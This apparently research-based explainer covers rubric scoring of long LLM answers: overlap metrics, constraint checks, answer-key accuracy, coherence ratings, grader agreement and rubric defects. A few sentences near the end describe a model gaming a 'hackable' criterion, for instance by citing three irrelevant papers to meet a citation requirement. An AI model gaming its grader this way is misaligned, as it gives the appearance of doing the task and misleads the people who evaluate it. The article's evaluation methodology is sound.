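# Scoring long answers from language models with rubrics: constraint checks, factual accuracy against an answer key, and coherence ratings

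## Why long answers are scored with rubrics

A rubric is a written list of what an answer can earn points for, with a rule for scoring each item. Researchers use rubrics to test large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text and write replies to users. They write one when a model's answer runs to a paragraph or more and no standard formula separates good answers from bad ones. A one-word reply, such as the name of France's capital, is easy to mark right or wrong. But a 150-word reply about the moons of Jupiter can have most of its numbers right and one wrong, list the moons out of order, and run a dozen words too long. A single right-or-wrong mark would lose nearly all of that information. Many rubrics therefore combine three kinds of score: yes-or-no checks that the answer follows its instructions, the share of facts that match a prepared answer key,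 and a rating of how coherent the text is, on a scale of a few points.

### Where the automatic metrics fail

A long-form answer is a paragraph or more in reply to an open question, roughly as *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) defines it. In *ELI5* (2019), a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the average answer has 6.6 sentences, or 130 words. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) analyzed three collections of long answers and found that around half of the sentences do not answer the question directly, but instead give examples, background or other supporting material.

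Two good answers to the same question may share very little wording. The simplest automatic metric, exact match, in its strict form gives the point only if an answer is identical to a reference answer, so nearly every long answer scores zero. A looser form searches the answer for a short expected string. This works better than one might expect. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared several metrics with human ratings, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On factual questions with several short answers each, the string search averaged 0.41. But a search for "3,122" succeeds even if the answer gives that number for the wrong moon, and it fails if the answer says "about 3,100".

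Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. BLEU, which was developed for machine translation, measures how many short runs of words in the answer also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. One common version divides twice the length of that sequence by the total number of words in the two texts.

Suppose the reference contains the sentence "Europa is 3,122 km across and circles Jupiter in 3.55 days." One model writes "Europa is 3,212 km across and circles Jupiter in 3.55 days." Ten of the eleven words match in order (counting each number as a word), so the score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total words in both sentences, is 20/22, or 0.91. Another model writes "With a diameter of 3,122 km, Europa needs 3.55 days for one orbit." Only "3,122", "km", "3.55" and "days" match in order,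 so the score is 8/24, or 0.33. The false sentence scores much higher than the true one because swapping two digits loses only one match, while rephrasing the sentence loses most of them.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that took first place on the public leaderboard for ELI5, then examined ROUGE-L, the metric behind that ranking. Repeating the question five times, with no answer, scored 20.0 out of 100. RAG, a system that looked up documents before writing, scored 16.1, about the same as a randomly chosen answer to another question. Their own system scored 24.4, higher than the longest human reference answers at 21.2. Yet when volunteers compared the system's answers with the human ones side by side, 68% preferred the human answer and 14% the system's. The volunteers reported that both were often fluent but that one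 eventually went off topic. Current models write far better than that system did, but better models don't fix the flaw in the metric.

Answer length also distorts overlap scores for reasons unrelated to quality, and not in a consistent direction. Krishna and colleagues repeated the question five times because longer outputs scored higher on ELI5. In Xian and colleagues' data, ROUGE-L fell as answers grew. This is probably because a short answer gains overlap as it approaches the reference's length, while adding text beyond that length lowers the proportion that overlaps.

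Embedding similarity was meant to fix the problem of phrasing. A neural network turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that words with similar uses get similar lists. A metric such as BERTScore then measures how close the embeddings of the answer's words are to those of the reference. "Across" and "diameter" get similar embeddings, but so do 3,122 and 3,212, so an answer with the wrong number can still score well.

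Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, tested this weakness with 350 questions whose answers sit in a table. They had a model write a full-sentence answer to each question from a single row. For half of the questions, they first replaced the cell containing the answer with a different value from the same column, so that the model wrote a fluent, realistic but false answer. Human checkers confirmed that about 94% of the answers meant to be right were right and 98% of those meant to be wrong were wrong. Wolff and Hulsebos then scored both groups against the true cell values with BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a standardised BLEU. For either metric, the two sets of scores overlapped so heavily that no cut-off could separate right answers from wrong ones.

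Two of their examples, from a different set of table questions, show that BERTScore and SacreBLEU can fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones. One question asked for the population of a Canadian city. The correct answer, 1,375, got a BERTScore of 0.83, and a wrong answer, 45,000, got 0.81. Another question asked how long a football team had existed, and the reference answer was "since 1908". A correct answer scored 0.5 out of 100 on SacreBLEU, while an answer that dated the team to 1974 scored 1.0.

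Overlap metrics do work reasonably well on some questions. Xian and colleagues computed the correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings separately for seven models. On open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers, the correlation ranged from −0.14 to 0.29, which makes the metric nearly useless there. On factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.75, at least as good as the language model they tried as a grader. Shared words are decent evidence of shared content when a question has a closed answer and the reference is close to the only sensible response. Even then, the metric gives one score for the whole text, so it can't locate an error such as a wrong diameter or show whether a model garbles numbers or leaves them out.

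### From one overall verdict to a list of criteria

People can evaluate the answers by reading them, but this is slow and difficult. The volunteers in the study by Krishna and colleagues took about two minutes per pair of answers, often did not know the subject, and struggled most when an answer was partly right. Human reading is also expensive. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the spread of LLM judges, which are language models that evaluate the output of language models, to this cost.

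A judge with a good reference answer can still make mistakes when it gives only an overall preference. Fan and colleagues collected 7,323 pairs of answers of similar quality. The task was to decide, given an expert reference, which answer in each pair was better or whether they tied. Graders with doctorates matched the expert label 79.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for ROUGE and 53.3% for BERTScore. The best language model in the main comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, reached 60.9%. That model dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about judges at the end of 2026.

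Results were better when the question was narrow. Wolff and Hulsebos also gave their right and wrong answers to an LLM judge, a mid-sized open model, with the expected value and an instruction to conclude yes or no, which is in effect a rubric with one item. The judge accepted 95.8% of the right answers and rejected at least 98% of the wrong ones. More detailed instructions also helped in Xian and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.55 on the ambiguous factual questions. It also rose on the Yahoo questions, but not consistently on the Wikipedia ones.

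Grading a long answer involves many narrow questions of this sort. A rubric lists them as criteria, which the grader, a person or an LLM judge, scores separately. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the rubric for a prompt x as a set R(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_K}, where each c is one criterion. The rubric depends on x because many rubrics are specific to one question and would make no sense for the next.

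The word "rubric" comes from education. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from teachers. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, so the grader never has to judge degree. Chen and colleagues regard the holistic kind as more a forerunner than a true rubric. That seems right for long answers, because a single overall mark brings back the problem that a list of criteria was supposed to solve.

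According to *PReMISE* (2026), an LLM judge with a written rubric has become the usual substitute for a formula in scoring writing, dialogue and other open-ended tasks. The paper also warns that changing the rubric changes what the judge measures, even when the judge stays the same. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without seeing how the criteria are worded.

### An example with four moons

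A small constructed case is enough to show all three kinds of score. The question asks for Jupiter's four largest moons, with the diameter and orbital period of each. The answer key, meaning the reference facts stored as separate entries, has eight cells:

| Moon | Diameter (km) | Orbital period (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Io | 3,643 | 1.77 |
| Europa | 3,122 | 3.55 |
| Ganymede | 5,268 | 7.15 |
| Callisto | 4,821 | 16.69 |

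Even a key this short requires decisions. It rounds the orbital periods, which NASA's *Moons of Jupiter Lithograph* (2009) lists as 1.769, 3.551, 7.155 and 16.689 days. Three of the diameters match NASA's fact table for the moons, but the table lists Ganymede's as 5,262 km and the key has 5,268 km. Both figures are in use. A grader who requires the key's exact digits would mark down an answer taken from NASA.

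The question also sets four constraints, which are requirements that an answer either meets or does not. The answer must have at most 150 words, describe the moons in order outward from Jupiter, use continuous prose, and be suitable for a twelve-year-old.

Answer A is 163 words long, which breaks the length constraint, but it meets the other three constraints. It gives seven of the eight cells and gets six right. The error is Europa's diameter, which it gives as 3,212. A grader rates its coherence 3 out of 3. Answer B meets all four constraints but gives only the four diameters, all correct, and the grader rates its coherence 2.

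### Three kinds of number

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) lists factual consistency, organisation and instruction following among the qualities that BLEU and ROUGE often miss. These correspond to the accuracy, coherence and constraint scores, respectively. The paper treats them as separate qualities, and their scores are also different kinds of number, which is easy to forget when they are all in one spreadsheet.

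Each constraint is scored 1 or 0. Answer A gets 0 for length and 1 for each of the other three constraints, and Answer B gets 1 for all four. A near miss gets no credit, so 163 words and 400 words both score 0. "Three of four constraints met" is a good summary, but it counts being thirteen words too long the same as being too hard for any child to follow.

The factual score, called fact recall, is the number of key entries that the answer states correctly divided by the number of entries in the key. Answer A scores 6/8, or 0.75, and Answer B scores 4/8, or 0.50. Each score combines eight yes-or-no decisions. The scale has a true zero and equal steps, so an answer with six correct entries scores twice as high as an answer with three. The score depends heavily on how the key is divided into entries. A key that also listed the moons' names would have twelve entries, and both answers would score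 higher with no change to their text.

Coherence is how well the parts of an answer are ordered and connected, regardless of whether they are true. It is rated on an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no known distances between them. A 3 is better than a 2 and a 2 is better than a 1, but the rubric's descriptions of what earns each rating do not establish that the two steps are equally large. Averaging the ratings treats these steps as equal. Two answers rated 1 and 3 have the same mean as two answers rated 2 and 2, yet the pairs may not be equally coherent. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, has the designer assign an explicit value between 0 and 1 to each level. This still assumes distances between the levels, but the assumption is explicit and can be disputed.

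Answer A scores higher on facts and coherence, and Answer B scores higher on constraints. To judge which answer is better overall, we also have to decide how much weight to give each score.

### Measuring whether two graders agree

A rubric score is only useful if a second grader, with the same rubric and the same answer, would arrive at much the same score. Researchers check this by having two graders mark the same material independently. Take 100 yes-or-no criteria:

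| | Grader 2: met | Grader 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: met** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Grader 1: not met** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The graders give the same verdict on 70 + 10 of the 100 criteria, so raw agreement is 0.80. Grader 2 would have matched Grader 1 just as often by marking every criterion "met".

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Pe is calculated as if each grader gave verdicts at random but in their own overall proportions. Two graders who each mark 80% of criteria "met" would then both say "met" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the criteria and "not met" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so Pe is 0.68. If their observed agreement is 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375,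 a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If one of the graders simply marked every criterion "met", kappa would be 0.

Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, also describes a version that treats chance agreement as if each grader tossed a fair coin. Pe is then 0.5, and the table above gives a kappa of 0.60. Kappa also depends on how unevenly the verdicts are split. If the same 80 agreements had been 40 "met" and 40 "not met", with the 20 disagreements still falling 10 each way, Cohen's version would also give 0.60. When nearly every answer passes a rubric, a low kappa can therefore reflect the scarcity of failures as much as careless grading.

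Macro F1 handles the imbalance differently, by scoring each verdict separately and averaging the two scores with equal weight. The score for "met" is twice the number of criteria that both graders mark "met", divided by the total number of "met" verdicts from the two graders, which gives 140/160 = 0.875. The same calculation for "not met" gives 20/40 = 0.50, so the average is about 0.69. Because the rare verdict counts for half of the result, disagreement about failures is easy to see. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses macro F1 because plain accuracy can mislead when most criteria get the same verdict. It also notes that the score is the same whichever grader is treated as the reference. The protocol comes from HealthBench, an earlier set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

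The same table of verdicts gives 0.80, 0.69 or 0.375 depending on the measure, and published figures vary in the same way. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an automated grader with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 met-or-not-met verdicts, and found raw agreement of 0.945, macro F1 of 0.930 and kappa of 0.861. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges mark the same reports from AI research tools, the judges agreed on 78.5% of the criteria, but kappa was only 0.53. One paper's macro F1 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with another paper's kappa.

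Ratings on a scale also need a measure that accounts for the size of a disagreement, because plain kappa treats a 2 against a 3 the same as a 1 against a 3. Exact agreement can be much lower than agreement within one step. Rao and Callison-Burch tested an LLM judge on four ordinal criteria for chatbot replies, and it matched the reference rating exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step of it 85% to 93% of the time.

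Krippendorff's alpha accounts for such near misses by giving more weight to larger gaps between scores. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of graders. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or noise. It treats the ratings as numbers with equal steps, and it depends on which answers are in the sample. Graders who differ by half a point will have a high ICC on answers that range from very bad to excellent, and a low one if the answers are about equally good.

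## Writing the criteria

If a criterion is ambiguous, even careful graders will give different verdicts, so most of the work on a rubric comes before anyone grades an answer.

Writing the criteria starts with a list of what a good answer needs. For the question about Jupiter's moons, most of the items, such as the figures and the four constraints, come from the question's wording. Other needs are only implied. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. The answer about the moons has to suit a twelve-year-old, who probably needs an explanation of "orbital period", so that belongs on the list too.

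The designer then splits the list into statements that a grader can judge one at a time. Under the criterion "Gives Europa's diameter and orbital period correctly", an answer that gets only one of the two right receives no credit, and some graders will be tempted to pass such an answer anyway. When fully split, the moon rubric has eight factual criteria, one for each cell of the answer key, and four criteria for the constraints.

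How finely to split the criteria depends on the task. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses 30 per case because most cases in its pilot needed between 28 and 32. Too few criteria missed the core of a case, while too many spread the score over minor details. Zhang and colleagues wanted only the essential conditions for choosing between two answers, and most of their rubrics have four to six criteria.

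If a rubric lists only required content, an answer loses no points for adding something false or harmful, so the designer also writes criteria for faults. For example, an answer might lose two points for meeting the criterion "States that Europa is larger than Ganymede." These criteria need careful wording because "met" means that the answer has the fault. Under the standard instructions in Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software, the LLM judge should mark a fault criterion "met" when the answer makes the error and "not met" when the answer mentions the error only to warn against it.

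Finally, the designer tests the draft on answers of known quality. Suppose the draft has the four constraint criteria and a fifth, "Gives a diameter and an orbital period for each moon". An answer with eight invented figures can meet all five. If the eight factual criteria replace the fifth, the same answer meets four of twelve.

Trial grading also shows which criteria the grader can't apply. Rao and Callison-Burch had an LLM judge classify the length of chatbot replies. It caught 70% of the replies labelled too brief in the reference data, but only 14% of those labelled too wordy. A word limit would be an obvious fix. Graded examples can also help a little. On student answers to college chemistry questions, the judge matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 yes-or-no verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

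### How physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria

For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, according to Chen and colleagues. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the physicians had practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations were synthetic, and others came from people trying to make models fail.

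According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion consists of a statement and a positive or negative number of points. Most criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 criteria to grade 3,474 AI-written summaries from Google's search results. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid. The median summary had 12 criteria, with a range of 2 to 48.

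*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reproduces one of these rubrics in full. It is for answers to a user who is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. Nine criteria are worth 7 to 10 points each, 75 in total. For example, an answer earns 10 points for saying the staff will arrange an urgent transfer and 7 for advising raised hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. Five more criteria each deduct 10 points. One penalises manoeuvres that a woman in labour could never perform on herself, and another penalises steam from boiled herbs as a treatment for fever.

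Even this rubric has flaws. Two criteria each give 10 points for advice about transfer, and a third deducts 10 for omitting it, so one omission counts three times. Another criterion gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, while another penalizes advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A grader could reasonably apply both to an answer that recommends light pressure on the abdomen.

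### Specific and general criteria

A grader who knows nothing about astronomy can apply the criterion "Gives Europa's diameter as 3,122 km". "The figures are accurate" is much harder to apply because the grader has to know the figures or look them up, and an LLM judge that misremembers Europa's diameter may accept 3,212 km. But specific criteria cover only what their author foresaw. If an answer adds that Io has a thick, breathable atmosphere, none of the eight factual criteria apply to that error. A general criterion such as "Makes no false statement about the moons" does, but the grader has to recognize that the statement is false.

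Dhole and Agichtein tested how much specificity helps, using HealthBench questions. LLM judges of several sizes compared a physician's answer with a deliberately bad one under four conditions:

- no rubric
- five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
- 37 narrower criteria shared by many questions
- the criteria written for that question

The judges picked the physician's answer most reliably when they used criteria written for that question. With broad criteria, they often passed both answers, which produced a tie. The test probably overstates the advantage of specific criteria. A model wrote the bad answers by following rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, so many were presumably irrelevant, and that failure is easy to spot with question-specific criteria. A fluent, relevant answer with one dangerous error would be a harder test.

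General criteria are also practical because the designer writes them once and they measure the same qualities on every question. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, uses one set of 23 criteria. An answer gains 6 points for passing one of its safety criteria and loses 5 for failing it, but can lose at most 1 on a formatting criterion. ClinConsensus uses both general and case-specific criteria. Physicians write criteria for each case and combine them with shared ones from a bank of 73.

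A mix of specific and general criteria seems best for factual questions. The specific criteria test the facts the designer knows matter, and a few general ones let the grader report anything else. The specific criteria take the most work because an expert has to write new ones for every question, which is the main reason researchers have tried to get models to write rubrics.

### How good are rubrics written by models?

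Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in areas such as chat, coding and safety, each labelled with a human preference for one answer. The team favoured difficult pairs, including ones where the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. The annotators worked from the request alone, so that they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they already liked.

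LLM judges then chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric that the same model had written, or with the human one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven models:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
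| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Guessing would give 50%. For all seven models, the human rubrics beat the model's own by 22 to 28 points. The judge was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the criteria. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which appearances mislead. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may write better rubrics.

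A rubric written by a model can reverse a judge's verdict. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing information and ask for it, while the model-written rubric checked the arithmetic. Using the model's rubric, the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

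Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched ones hallucinations, which seems too strong, because the human rubrics list only essentials and an extra criterion may be sensible. Still, sampling more rubrics didn't make up for the missing essentials. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per request, and 85.3% with eight.

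CheckEval, the method that recovered the most human criteria, starts from broad criteria chosen by people, which suggests that a little human guidance helps a lot. Chen and colleagues describe a different approach, in which a model drafts the rubric, experts refine it once, and LLM judges apply it to many answers.

**Retrieval.** Dhole and Agichtein's method, RubricRAG, searches a collection for the 20 questions most similar to a new health question and gives the model their physician-written rubrics as examples for writing a new one. By a measure of textual similarity, the share of physicians' criteria missing from the model's rubric fell from 56% without examples to 41% with them, and the share of invented criteria fell from 56% to 42%. The rubrics also became more repetitive, with near-duplicates rising from 12.6% to 17.0% of all pairs of criteria.

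The more practical test compares how the model's rubric and the physicians' rubric rank answers. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.55 with retrieved ones. Retrieval helps, but a correlation of 0.55 is too low for the model's rubric to replace the physicians'.

The rubrics for the labour question have a cruder problem. Without examples, the model assigned negative points to five criteria that describe good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it satisfies, so an ideal answer would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. With retrieved examples, only one of the five penalties had this fault. If the mistake was common, it would help explain why the average score was −0.04 under rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.37 under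 the physicians' rubrics.

**Refinement in stages.** In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used models to write rubrics for about 110,000 questions in three stages. First, a model is given a sample answer and a list of principles, such as testing one thing per criterion, and drafts criteria. Next, several models do the same, and a model merges their drafts and removes repetition. Finally, a model analyzes two of the best answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, a requirement that the code handle a particular edge case efficiently might replace "Is the code correct?"

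Li and colleagues judged the rubrics by training a model on them and testing it on HealthBench. Rubrics that a single model wrote in one step led to a score of 60.9. Adding the sample answers and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. When they replaced the rubrics in an existing training set but kept its questions, the score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. This is good evidence that the rubrics are useful for training, but indirect evidence about the criteria, since a model can improve even if many of them are wrong or superfluous. For instance, Li and colleagues' principles call for 3 to 25 criteria, but their writing and medical rubrics average more than 30.

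The two projects differ on whether rubric writers should see any answers. Zhang and colleagues hid them to avoid bias, while Li and colleagues found that criteria written from the question alone tend to be generic. The difference is partly due to their purposes. Training needs criteria that distinguish between strong answers, and criteria drawn from the best available answers do this well. In an evaluation, however, such criteria may reward whatever those answers happened to contain, so it seems safer to write the criteria from the question first and use sample answers only to test them.

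Li and colleagues also left out penalties. With penalties included, the trained model scored 63.2 on HealthBench instead of 66.2, a drop they attribute to graders' poor accuracy on negative criteria. A negative criterion is worth including only if the grader can reliably spot the fault it describes.

### Common defects and their repairs

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, classify the ways in which a rubric can go wrong. Experts criticized 85 rubrics, some by people and some by models, over four rounds. A language model proposed categories from the first round of criticisms, and the experts revised them until new rubrics stopped producing new kinds of defect. They ended up with nine, which the moon question can illustrate:

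| Defect | Faulty version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Double-barrelled | "Gives Io's diameter and orbital period correctly" | "Gives Io's diameter as 3,643 km"; separately, "Gives Io's orbital period as 1.77 days" |
| Vague | "Is reasonably short" | "Has at most 150 words" |
| No reference to check against | "Gives Ganymede's diameter correctly" | "Gives Ganymede's diameter as 5,260 to 5,270 km" |
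| Redundant | "Describes the moons in order outward from Jupiter" and "Moves from the nearest moon to the farthest" | Keep the first only |
| Misaligned with the task | "Uses the technical terms an astronomer would expect" | "Explains any technical term in everyday words" |
| Too rigid | "Contains the sentence 'Europa is 3,122 km across'" | "Gives Europa's diameter as 3,122 km, in any wording" |
| Satisfied by a surface sign | "Contains at least eight numbers" | One criterion for each cell of the answer key |
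| Missing | Nothing covers the request for continuous prose | "Uses no lists or tables" |
| Badly weighted | 5 points for prose, 1 point for all eight figures | 1 point for prose, 1 point for each figure |

A strict criterion is too rigid only if the designer invented the strictness. The rubric may enforce the 150-word limit exactly because the question sets it. Criteria can also be related without being redundant. If a task calls for a data file with certain fields, "the file opens" and "the file has the required fields" test different things, even though a file that fails the first can't pass the second. Aich and colleagues suggest removing one criterion and checking whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. If it does, the criterion was redundant.

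Making a criterion easier to check can also make it easier to game. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that each criterion measure one quality, describe something observable, and fit the purpose of the evaluation. They contrast "demonstrates excellent research", which is open to interpretation, with a requirement to cite at least three peer-reviewed sources. The second is easier to check, but a model could satisfy it with three irrelevant papers, which makes it close to what Aich and colleagues call "hackable". A better criterion would also require each source to support a specific claim in the answer. That takes more work to grade, and there may be no wording that is both quick to check and hard to game.

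### Detecting defects

To test whether defects can be found automatically, Aich and colleagues planted them in 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for workplace documents and half for command-line tasks. They made 720 damaged copies, each with one kind of defect in a quarter, half or three quarters of its criteria. The copies covered every kind of defect in the table except bad weighting, which the researchers tested separately.

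They then took 17 measurements of each rubric, most of them based on judgments by the language model GPT-5.5. For one, the model played five experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential. If n of N experts vote yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2). Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6, and one vote gives −0.6. This ratio fell most sharply when the planted criteria rewarded surface signs.

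A simple statistical classifier used the changes in the 17 measurements to identify the planted defect. It was correct in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of its large errors came from confusing vague criteria with those that lacked a reference, or misaligned criteria with rigid ones. When Aich and colleagues treated each of these pairs as a single category, accuracy rose to 89.4%.

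Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model at the time, reached only 56.7% when it read each rubric and named the defect. It recognized just 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and called far too many "misaligned". It also failed on all 60 rubrics whose factual criteria had lost their reference values, which is worrying for anyone who wants a model to check a rubric before use. The comparison with the classifier isn't quite fair, because the classifier used the change in each measurement from the undamaged original, while Claude had only one version of each rubric. A designer with a new draft has no such original to compare it with, so the classifier's 75% is probably optimistic for everyday use.

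The experiment also showed that automatic quality checks can favour worse rubrics. Merging two criteria into one makes a rubric worse, but it raised the average relevance score because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. Rewarding models for writing "relevant" criteria would therefore encourage them to merge criteria.

Aich and colleagues also checked the weights in the original rubrics against the simulated experts' votes. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where this was possible, the criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. The paper describes these rubrics as weighted backwards. But people who knew the tasks had set the weights, and the panel was GPT-5.5 playing five roles, so the panel may have been wrong about some of the ten.

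## Yes-or-no checks that an answer obeys its constraints

The four constraints in the question about Jupiter's moons need different kinds of check. A short program can count the words and compare the total with 150. Another can check that the answer is continuous prose by looking for bullet points and table markup. A reader, either a person or an LLM judge, has to judge whether the text suits a twelve-year-old. It is harder to choose between a program and a reader for checking the order of the moons. A program can find where each moon's name first occurs, but it would wrongly fail an answer that opens with "Ganymede is the largest of Jupiter's moons" and then describes all four in the right order.

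### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check. There are 25 types of constraint, including length limits, required or forbidden words, a set number of paragraphs and a ban on commas. Zhou and colleagues built each prompt by adding one to three constraints to a basic request, so they did not have to split instructions into constraints. They used a model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited every prompt by hand.

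Even these checks can wrongly fail an answer. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the added asterisks make a search for the exact ending fail. IFEval therefore scores answers in two ways. Strict scoring tests the answer as written. Loose scoring tests the original and seven versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. If any of the eight passes, the constraint counts as met.

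Loose scoring prevents false failures caused by bold type and openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that breaks the rule. If the last paragraph of the 163-word Answer A has 20 words, loose scoring drops it, counts 143 words and passes the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. The two scores differed little in their tests, where GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints under strict scoring and 85.4% under loose scoring.

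### Constraints that need a reader

Most instructions also include requirements that no simple program can check. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions about content, language, style, format and number. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, half of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether each review is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. Small deviations count as failures, so if even one review has two sentences, the answer to the first of these questions is "no".

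The benchmark's score is the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR):

DRFR = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here rᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer to instruction i meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't, and mᵢ is the number of requirements in instruction i. The formula pools all the requirements, so instructions with more requirements count for more. If a model meets both requirements of one instruction and four of the eight in another, its DRFR is 6/10, or 0.60. Averaging the two instructions' scores, 1.00 and 0.50, would give 0.75.

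Qin and colleagues also tested whether the questions made graders more consistent. Three experts graded five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. For every pair of answers, the researchers recorded which one each expert scored higher, or whether the two tied. Agreement between the experts, measured by a version of kappa for several graders, was 0.28 with overall marks and 0.53 with the questions. The experts always used the questions second, and already knowing the models' answers may have raised their agreement a little.

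GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict on 89% of the questions, compared with 84% for crowd workers. It cost $19, while the experts cost $1,416. But OpenAI has since withdrawn that version of GPT-4, so *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) had to use a newer judge for InFoBench, while IFEval's original programs still worked. When Xu, Chen and colleagues had three LLM judges grade identical answers in *ComplexIF* (2026), switching judges moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. They recommend using programs to check format constraints, and for other constraints they trust the ranking more than the scores.

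### Share met and all met

Suppose an answer has k constraints, with verdicts v₁ to vₖ that are each 1 or 0. There are two common ways to summarize them:

share met = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

all met = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

Answer A breaks only the word limit and meets three of its four constraints, so its share met is 0.75 and its all-met score is 0. Answer B scores 1 on both. Over the two answers, the average share met is 0.875 and the average all-met score is 0.50.

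Benchmarks use different names for these scores. IFEval calls the share of constraints met "instruction-level accuracy" and the share of prompts with every constraint met "prompt-level accuracy". For CFBench, a Chinese benchmark, *STAIF* (2026) reports a constraint satisfaction rate, an instruction satisfaction rate, and a third rate that takes priorities into account.

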